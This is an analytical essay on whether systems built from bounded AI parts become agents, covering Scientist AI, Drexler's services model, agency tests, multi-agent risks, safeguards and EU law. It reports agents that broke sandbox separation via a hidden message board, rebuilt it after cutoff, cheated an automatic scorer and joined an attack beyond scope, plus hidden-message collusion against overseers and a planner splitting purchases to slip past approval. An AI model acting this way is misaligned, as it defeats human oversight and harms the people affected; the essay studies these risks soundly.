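A later version of the proposal tries to prove part of this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly underestimating the danger of related actions. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would still bring too high a risk of such a harm. Their main result is that

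*probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

They group all possible predictors by how well each does on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, measured among randomly initialised predictors before training. *C* is the most by which training could multiply the share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

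The result is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, but do not measure them for a real system. They expect *R* to be small because very few of the possible patterns of error would form a workable plan, and *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. A goal-seeking process could still develop inside the network by accident, but they argue that, to do harm, it would have to either appear in the system's written explanations or keep up a pattern of errors that training penalises. They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

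No current system meets these conditions. The 2026 paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what but does not supply a finished method. As of 2025, the techniques for generating theories had worked only on short theories about particular fields, using networks much smaller than leading AI models. As a short-term measure, Bengio and his co-authors planned to adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail. They expected this to give weaker assurances because such a model has already learned by imitating people.

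Scientist AI separates prediction from action more sharply than the open agency model does, because its predictor is meant to lack goals as well as permissions. But this separation protects people only while the rest of the system maintains it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. *AI Safety* therefore treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The 2026 proof covers a single predictor. It does not cover agents that people build around one, and it leaves for future work whether the guarantee holds when several predictors interact.

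## How a system of bounded parts can become an agent

Builders can turn ordinary language models into agents by writing a short program that keeps asking them questions, so that no person has to. Bengio and colleagues feared that people could do the same with their predictor.

### A year-long goal in five-minute calls

Suppose the owner of a ceramics shop in Lisbon sold €200,000 worth of tiles online last year and wants to reach €250,000 this year. She sets up a system with four parts:

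- The planner reads the goal and the record so far, and proposes the next step.
- The critic looks for faults in the proposal and either passes it on or sends it back.
- The executor carries out the step. It can send emails, change prices and buy advertisements.
- The memory is a file that holds the goal, the current plan and the results.

The planner, critic and executor are calls to a language model. Each call ends within five minutes and keeps nothing for the next one. A short program starts a new cycle every hour, which makes 8,760 cycles a year, or 26,280 calls if each cycle uses all three once.

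In February the planner reads that German customers often abandon their orders when they see the delivery charge, and it proposes a cheaper courier. The critic finds that the courier's insurance excludes ceramics, so the planner suggests asking for a special rate. The executor sends the email and notes in the file that the courier has promised an answer by Thursday. On Thursday a new planner call reads the note and follows it up. Each call is a bounded task in Drexler's sense, and none runs long enough to see the courier reply. Only the file and the program that keeps reopening it last all year, but they let the system work on German sales until December.

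The owner can now remove one part at a time. The columns in this table correspond to Chan and colleagues' four features of agency, and the entries are judgements about an imagined system:

| Version | Works out the steps | Acts with no person in between | Works towards the target | Links decisions over months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No planner, so the owner writes a fixed list of steps | No | Yes | No | No |
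| No critic | Yes, with more mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No executor | Yes | No | Yes, in its advice | Yes |
| No memory | Yes | Yes | Yes, within each cycle | No |
| The owner approves every action | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Removing the critic reduces agency the least. The system still pursues its target, but the shop loses a part that might have objected to a dishonest advertisement. Without the executor, the system becomes an adviser. But if the owner carries out its suggestions without much thought, her customers will notice little difference except that everything happens more slowly.

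Deleting the memory file may not be enough to remove the system's memory. If the planner can read the shop's sent emails and order book, it can work out most of what earlier cycles did, so some long-term planning returns. The scheduling program is the least intelligent component but one of the most important, because without it the system stops after a single round of planning and action.

Requiring human approval puts a person between the system and the world, but the system keeps its goal, plan and memory. Approval also takes time. If the executor proposes 40 actions a day and each takes three minutes to check, the owner spends two hours a day on approvals. She might save time by automatically approving anything that costs less than €50, but 20 advertisements at €40 each would then cost €800 a day without her seeing any of them.

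### Joining a planner to an executor

A reader raised this possibility in the online discussion of Rohin Shah's 2019 response to Drexler. Drexler had argued that a general agent would not arrive before comprehensive services, but the reader thought he had said little about why one would be hard to build afterwards. The reader asked why someone couldn't connect a plan maker to a plan executor and give the combined system access to other services over the internet. Drexler had written that a general agent would need its abilities integrated into one autonomous system that modifies itself, but the reader did not see why this would add much difficulty.

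Shah answered that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent. He took Drexler's term to mean a system that developers optimise as a whole, so that all its intelligence serves one long-term goal. A planner connected to an executor hasn't been trained that way, and its goal depends on what the user asks for.

Shah agreed that this did not clearly solve any major problem, but he thought people could intervene at the connections between the parts. The shop owner can read a plan before the executor acts on it, check it with a model that predicts what she would approve of, or change the goal in the file. She could not do this with an opaque agent that had a long-term goal. Shah also thought that only a similar agent could supervise an opaque one effectively. If that supervisor's goal was to predict human approval accurately, it might manipulate people into becoming more predictable.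 An approval model in a system of services would not search for ways to influence anyone.

Part of Shah's distinction has weakened since 2019. Nvidia rewarded Orchestrator-8B for correct final answers, which depended on other models' work, and OpenAI now trains some models in groups. As far as is known, neither company has trained a whole system on one year-long goal, but both optimise for results that several parts produce together. The shop's system still has places where the owner can intervene, but they help only if the owner uses them.

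### The part that combines the others

Someone or something has to decide how to use the modules. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that combining them to do well at unfamiliar tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. Developers would have to train an "overseer" for this, and it would probably need very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer ended up with a goal of its own, it could use all the other modules to pursue that goal, even if each of them was bounded.

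Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one. Ngo doubted that it could, because many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it often, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

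Ngo doubted that people should have to specify each module's job, or even understand it, because systems that learned their own internal divisions were already outperforming ones that people had designed. He did not object to modules themselves. Drexler's proposal, however, depends on services doing known tasks. Ngo pointed out that if the tasks didn't have to be known, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a collection of services could be unsafe in all the usual ways.

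The evidence since then partly supports his argument. Results from Orchestrator-8B and from the mixed teams of Kim and colleagues suggest that a coordinator does not have to be the most capable part. But Orchestrator-8B worked on questions with definite answers, which is much easier than running a shop for a year. It is also a language model with broad knowledge, so its success does not show that a narrow solver could coordinate other parts.

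Ngo also expected pressure to remove people from the system. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive and might give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. This goes further than Drexler's general concession that people can assemble services into agents, because it gives an ordinary commercial reason for doing so. Ngo still thought a superintelligent system of services would be significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe.

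### Testing the whole system

A test of agency should give the same result whether the builder calls the parts services, tools or agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed one based on cause and effect in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

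*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70*

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. In contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent either. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues classify the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the finished network, which no longer changes. They conclude that simple systems often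 get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Suppose the shop's discount emails, which used to bring in orders, begin to drive customers away. An executor that only follows instructions would keep sending them, as would a system that follows a fixed list of steps. In the complete loop, the planner reads in the file that orders fall after each mailing, and the emails stop. The system has adapted although none of its networks has changed. The travel assistant from the earlier Lisbon example would not adapt in this way. If taxi drivers started to misunderstand its notes, it would keep writing them the same way.

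It is harder to say whether the planner alone is an agent. Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do if it were aware of the change, and someone can tell a language model that discounts now backfire. If the model then recommends something else, it is arguably an agent even without the loop. The loop lets the system discover the change without anyone telling it.

Two parts can form an agent with an aim that neither has, so checking each part separately can miss that aim. Kenton and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, using a common design in which a critic predicts the reward for each possible action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's aim is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic's predictions. An analyst who treated only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that nothing in the system was trying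 to influence the world or the reward. When Kenton and colleagues describe the same system in less detail, as a single decision-maker, its incentive to influence both becomes visible.

The method works less well for teams. When a person and a robot share one objective, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so it cannot yet distinguish one agent from several that cooperate perfectly. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it.

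Their framework also applies to human approval. They consider an agent whose decisions a person can override, and find that the agent generally does better if it accounts for how the overrides work. In the shop, the file might show that the owner rejects large purchases and approves small ones. A planner that reads this could start splitting large purchases into small ones simply because those plans get approved, adapting to the approval step as it would to any other part of its environment.

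Kenton and colleagues say that the test's result depends on which variables the analyst includes and how coarsely the analyst describes the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that Kenton and colleagues do not define which variables count as "mechanisms", the ones that set how other variables behave. In one example, the method finds an agent only when those variables are included, although the underlying system is essentially the same either way. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. A system can also pass the test without being dangerous, as a mouse does.

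### Agency that the parts lack

Kenton and colleagues' definition is the starting point for a broader claim about composed systems. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that a system can have a high degree of agency even if its components have much less. They list three requirements, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

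- It generates actions towards an objective, using information from its environment.
- It represents how actions are related to outcomes.
- It adapts when that relationship changes, in a way that maintains or improves its performance.

They rate a language model as weak on the second requirement because it works from correlations between prompts and responses. A self-driving car does better because it models how steering and braking will change its position and speed. A loop can partly make up for the language model's weakness. If the shop's system lowers the price of blue tiles for a week and records the sales, it has run a small experiment and has evidence about what its action caused. The evidence is imperfect because a holiday or a competitor's sale might explain the change.

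Miehling and colleagues support their claim mainly with research from fields such as psychology and neuroscience, including work on how infants learn by handling objects and how people in groups correct one another's confidence. They stress that this kind of agency does not appear automatically and that builders have to provide the conditions for it. They give reasons to expect it but do not measure it in a working AI system. Language models have improved since March 2025, so the agency of a composed system today may come more from its parts than they assumed.

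Their most useful argument is that agents that are each free to choose only the means to a goal can together have some freedom over goals. When one agent divides its task and assigns a piece to another, it sets that agent's goal. The longer the chain of assignments, the more weakly the original human instruction constrains what the last agent does.

To raise sales, the shop's planner might ask for more customer reviews. A subagent working on reviews might ask another to contact everyone who has ever bought a tile, and that one might ask for a rival shop's customer list. Each request is a plausible way to carry out the one before it, but the owner would never have made the last one. Monitoring every subgoal by hand would be too slow at the scale companies have in mind. Miehling and colleagues note that giving the job to another agent brings back the original problem, because that agent would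 need monitoring too.

### Why builders add agency

Holden Karnofsky, who promoted the idea of keeping AI as a tool, said that most software calculates which action would do best on some measure, then shows the result to the user. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action. If the two steps are separate, as they are in the shop's system, changing only the second turns a tool into an agent.

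In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that users will keep making this change. People generally want results, so a shop owner would rather have more sales than good advice about sales. Having a person approve each decision also slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, if approval takes half the time per decision, better software can at most double the speed. Suppose a cycle in the shop takes 10 minutes of computing and four hours of waiting for the owner. Removing the wait makes the system 25 times as fast. If better software cuts the computing to one minute, removing the wait makes it 241 times as fast, so the incentive to stop requiring the owner's approval grows as the software improves.

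People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, even clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

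Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. A system that can choose what to study next, when to stop calculating or which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also choose not to act, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

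Much of Gwern's evidence, however, concerns choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image a network processes in most detail. A network can make such choices without pursuing a goal in the world for any length of time. The evidence therefore supports building adaptive systems more strongly than it supports giving them a year-long objective and control over money.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents are better seen as specialising in different things than as competing. He agreed that people would build agents, but he thought the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence was to train a large model to predict a fixed collection of data. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" that had taken 99.9% of the computation, with a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. Agents could then get most of their intelligence from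 models that were not agents.

That proportion describes an old model, and later systems such as o3 had much more reinforcement learning. But even if Barak is still right about where the intelligence comes from, the whole system can be an agent. The shop's loop, which consists of a file, some instructions and a short program, is also a light adapter. Barak's picture is more encouraging for control, because if the large model has no goals of its own, people can inspect or switch off the small part that supplies them.

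A tool could also recommend that its operator turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the operator's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so he argues that for many goals the best plan would be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could just have the operator consult the tool often and follow its advice. In the shop, a tool with no goal of its own could truthfully report that sales would rise faster if the owner stopped checking every advertisement.

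Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that people can give tools finite instructions. They argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop should not create an agent that keeps making them. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool's work but not what the plan contains. The discussion did not settle how far a toy example applies to real systems. One commenter asked the more practical question of how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. The owner's €50 limit is such a step, and it requires no clever plan from the tool.

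### What staying with tools might cost

At the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to put a figure on the economic incentive. He compared a "Tool World", where AI only helps people work and do research, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can replace workers and multiply. Output in the two worlds is

*Tool World: K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)*

*Agent World: K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1 − α)*

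where *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, ω is how many people one agent can replace, and α is capital's share of output, about a third. If agents double the effective workforce, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%, even before they speed up research.

Across many simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations. The report variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at about three, 3.6 or nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A steady lead of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as large, so the higher figures probably reflect a minority of simulations with explosive growth.

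Sytsma describes the scenarios as extremes, not predictions. In the model, AI agents are safe and perfect substitutes for human labour, and companies can introduce them without disruption or political resistance. Tool World's slower growth is largely built into the model, because the human population limits its workforce. On these assumptions, staying with tools until 2045 would make sense if it brought other benefits, such as greater safety, worth roughly 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk.

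The comparison cannot isolate the value of agency, because Tool World's AI is narrow and assistive while Agent World's is general and autonomous. Neither world contains the kind of system Drexler proposed, which is general without being a single autonomous agent. If such a system could do most of what people want, some of the gain that Sytsma attributes to agents might be available without them, though the model does not estimate how much.

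### Agents that were meant to be separate

Agents can also connect themselves. OpenAI had placed the agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments) to test how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their underlying abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

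Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that around 700 took part in the attack. They began by trying to cheat on the test, and many thought their assigned tasks were impossible. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report adds that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to get the automatic scorer to accept the results. The agents pursued goals that they could not have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

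The group came to resemble the shop's loop, although nobody had designed it that way. The message board served as a shared memory. One agent became a major coordinator and issued about a tenth of all the assignments posted during its active periods. Agents that received assignments often delegated parts of them to others, which formed the chain of subgoals that Miehling and colleagues describe, even though these agents were not supposed to be in contact. The investigators sampled the records of 30 agents and found that nine had done work that traced back to the coordinator.

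Their original assignments also differed. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that they were running on various models and taking various tests. In its recorded reasoning, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope, but justified continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Drexler expected differences between parts to make collusion harder, but these agents cooperated despite their different assignments once they could communicate and faced similar difficulties.

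After OpenAI cut off an earlier message board, the agents set up another. A separation specified in a design can fail if the parts share any resource where they can leave messages, particularly when they are good at finding weaknesses in software. An operator therefore has to test whether the parts are able to get around the separation, and keep testing after closing one route.

It is a much weaker test of Drexler's claim about specialists. These agents were general language models, and many were copies of one another. Each could read a request for help, understand the problem, and take on a job outside its assignment. A route planner could do none of this, so a message board would be useless to it. The agents' cooperation may also have depended on similar training, which separately built specialists might not share.

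The incident therefore tested limits on what the parts were permitted to do, with almost no limits on what they were able to do. It is highly relevant to current composed systems, whose parts are often copies of a general model, but it does not show what would happen in a system made entirely of narrow solvers. Mixed systems fall in between. A single general model in the pool with access to such a board could take an assignment from it and call the specialists one by one, and each would do its usual job.

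## Risks that remain when every part is bounded

Drexler never claimed that a world of AI services would be safe, and his 2019 report lists five dangers. Two involve a system that pursues a goal: people might use the services to build a dangerous agent, or connected services might start to behave like one without anyone intending it. The other three need only broad capability:

- Bad actors could use advanced services to do harm on purpose.
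- Useful services could threaten other people's jobs, businesses, privacy or military security, even if nobody meant any harm.
- Seductive services could harm the people who enjoy them. Drexler's examples are addictive games, comfortable filter bubbles, and messages optimised for appeal whether or not they are true.

A fraudster who uses a translation service to write convincing letters already has a goal, so it hardly matters whether the service has one. Keeping a composed system from becoming an agent therefore does little to reduce these three dangers, and increasing its capability makes them worse.

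Bounding the task does not remove the risk either. A service that picks news articles for the traveller in Lisbon can meet every condition for a well-defined problem and still leave her badly misinformed. It takes in her reading history, returns ten articles, succeeds if she reads them, and finishes within a second.

Drexler expects AI services to provide some remedies, such as ways to detect bad actors and defend against them. If services already do nearly everything, people also have less reason to build a general agent, and anyone who builds one can use services to analyse and monitor it. He is less hopeful about disruption, where both sides may have legitimate interests, and about seductive services, whose victims welcome them.

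His list leaves out two other dangers. Services that each work as intended can cause accidents when they interact, and it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for harm that many services caused together.

### Accidents between parts that work

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. None of these failures requires the group as a whole to have a goal.

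Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes, and the two specialists decided what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment is small, and telling both models which country they were in might have solved the problem. But the result poses a difficulty for Drexler's picture of narrow solvers, because specialised training created the incompatibility, and each specialist would have passed a test on its own country's rules.

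For conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Suppose, for example, that a lake can support 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If five boats take 10 tonnes each, they leave 50, which grows back to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake. A single boat taking 12 tonnes would do no lasting damage, so testing one boat alone would not reveal the problem.

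German petrol stations provide a real case of apparent collusion. From 2017 many of them adopted software that set prices using past prices, competitors' prices and the weather. Where only two stations competed, the software raised their margins over wholesale prices by 28%, compared with 9% across all markets with more than one station. The likelier explanation is that the programs learned not to undercut each other. Better demand forecasts could also raise margins, but they would not obviously explain why the rise was three times as large where there was only one rival. Each program had only the bounded job of setting one station's prices, and the result could arise without its developers intending it.

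Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing interests that differ from everyone else's.

Collusion also threatens Drexler's argument that rival parts will expose one another's deceptions. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one language model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. The success rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The experimenters told the models to do this, so the result doesn't show whether models tend to do it uninstructed.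 But it does show that an operator who reads every message between two parts may still miss hidden content.

### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Tests of individual parts can miss misuse as well as accidents. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in a simulated market, describes a classification of risks by Bisconti and colleagues. They note that failures can spread through a group of agents, and that agents can collude, even when each one follows its own rules. They add that this can happen among the systems responsible for oversight.

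A tester cannot solve the problem by trying every combination. Thirty solvers form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion groups in all, and each new solver doubles the total. In a product with fixed connections, such as the Lisbon assistant, only a few of these groups work together, so its makers can test those. In an open network, where agents find one another and buy services as they need them, nobody knows in advance which groups will form. The parts may also belong to different companies, none of which can test the whole system or knows when another has updated its model.

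Testing the parts is still worthwhile because it takes fewer resources than testing the whole, can find rare faults that a test of the whole might never trigger, and makes later failures easier to trace. But passing such a test is evidence only about how that part behaves under the test conditions. The two driving models would have needed testing together on the same road.

### Who is responsible

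In the earlier example, four agents wrote a financial report together, and Agent C mistook nine months' revenue for a full year's. Suppose a different company supplied each agent, and a pension fund sold its shares because of the report. Agent C made the mistake, but the orchestrator's supplier could have added a check, and the fund chose to rely on figures that no person had verified. If the companies kept good records, an investigator can at least find the error. The driving models would be a harder case even with perfect records, because each model followed the rules it had learned.

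Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands" and think legal structures similar to those in corporate law could work for groups of agents. Someone harmed by a company can sue it without first identifying the employee responsible. This approach is promising for a group of agents that one company owns, but a loose network may have no common owner and no money to pay damages, and its membership may change before anyone can sue.

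Proving collusion would be difficult too. *Institutional AI* describes work by Idowu and colleagues (2026), who examined whether measures against human collusion, such as fines, audits and rewards for whistleblowers, could be adapted to AI agents. The open problems include working out which agent was responsible, coping with agents that can easily change identity, and telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

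### Safeguards for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose that capable agents should deal with one another inside a specially designed market, with several layers of protection in case one fails. They acknowledge that many of the measures are not yet fully developed, and the nearest precedents often come from outside AI. The costs in this table are mostly inferences from how each measure would work:

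| Safeguard | How it would work | Closest thing already tried | Main cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Agents reach the outside world only through monitored gateways | Sandboxes for testing AI agents | Agents can do less, and do it more slowly |
| Identity | Each agent has an unforgeable digital key linked to its legal owner | Digital certificates for websites | Less privacy, and delays for temporary agents |
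| Reputation and deposits | Agents with bad records lose access, and risky jobs require a deposit | Seller ratings and security deposits | New and small suppliers struggle to enter |
| Circuit breakers | Unusual activity slows or stops trading automatically | Trading halts on stock exchanges | False alarms also stop honest work |
| Human oversight | Independent, trained people can investigate and intervene | Human approval of an agent's actions | Delay, and the cost of staff |
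| Detection of capable groups | Monitors look for clusters of agents whose joint abilities suddenly grow | Analysis of human social networks | Extensive monitoring of private dealings |

Insulation limits usefulness most directly. A market with no outside connections would be much safer, but it could not book a flight or send an email. Every connection that makes it useful is also a possible escape route, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. They suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control. Sandboxes have a mixed record, since OpenAI's did not stop its agents from finding one another in July 2026.

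Deposits have to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose an agent's owner could gain €1,000 by cheating and has a one-in-five chance of losing the deposit. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if the deposit is more than €5,000. A large company can easily set aside that much for each job, but a small one with a hundred jobs in progress would need half a million euros. Deposits also do nothing to deter an agent that pursues something other than money, unless its owner can control it.

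Human oversight becomes labour-intensive when harmful events are rare. If a market handles a million transactions a day and ten are harmful, an automatic monitor might catch nine of them but also flag one in every thousand harmless transactions. The overseers would then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. At five minutes each, checking them would take 84 hours a day, the full-time work of more than ten people, who would have to stay alert through about 110 false alarms for every real one. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable group of agents might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its overseers.

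A jump in a group's abilities is more worrying if its members are also gathering resources. Such a group is hard to track because agents can copy themselves, act through subagents, or disappear and start again under another name. They may also learn to stay just below a fixed alarm level, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the criteria secret, as financial auditors do.

Several layers of safeguards provide good protection only if they fail for different reasons, and some of these would fail together. For example, an agent that can forge an identity can escape a bad reputation and leave its victims with nobody to sue. A company or a sufficiently capable group of agents might also take control of the shared infrastructure and turn off the safeguards.

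Competition could also undermine the safeguards, even if no agent attacks them. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive than a careless one. If customers can't tell which agents are careful, they will choose the cheaper one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful suppliers charge more, but they accept that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

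Despite these difficulties, they argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can monitor and restrict dealings between agents more easily than they can align the hidden reasoning of one mind. This supports Drexler's view that visible divisions are useful for safety. But the advantage depends on the important dealings taking place inside the market and in a form people can understand. Hidden messages like those in the GPT-4 experiment would weaken it, and so would a part that was itself a very capable general model, since its reasoning would still be opaque.

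### How European law treats a composed system

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI on the providers of models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain two thresholds for how much computation went into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single basic calculation:

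- Above 10²³ FLOP, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider has to document the model and follow a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models.
- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

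Suppose a company connects ten language models, each trained separately with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their combined training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold for systemic risk, but each model used only a fifth of that threshold. All ten are probably general-purpose models, so their providers have the basic duties. But the Commission's classification rules apply to one model at a time and do not discuss groups of models that work together, so the combined system probably would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, however capable it was.

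The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It might designate one of the ten, perhaps the orchestrator, and it advises providers who dispute a classification to describe the tools they expect their model to use. But the power still applies only to individual models. The Act also defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which poorly fits harm that arises from interactions between ten models with modest capabilities.

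Developers' legal position may also depend on how they combine specialists. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. If a provider trains ten specialists from one base model and merges their weights, the result is still that model. If the specialists stay separate, they might also count as one model. Ten specialists with separate initial training runs would not count as one model, although users might see no difference.

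A builder who connects other companies' models usually takes on few of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Adding a router uses none, and the builder could also give each of the ten models further training worth 5% of its original computation and stay well below the limit.

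Limits on what a part can do and limits on what it is allowed to do have different legal effects. The Commission does not count a model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather as general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. But it does not exempt a highly capable general model from the systemic-risk category because of its safeguards. The provider of such a model therefore keeps its duties even if the model is confined to a narrow role in a modular system. This approach suits today's modular systems, whose parts are often large general models. It would suit Drexler's original picture much less well, because a system made entirely of narrow specialists might perform almost any task without containing a general-purpose model.

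Other parts of the Act regulate AI systems by their use, for example in hiring, and could apply to a composed system whatever its parts are. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and says its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.
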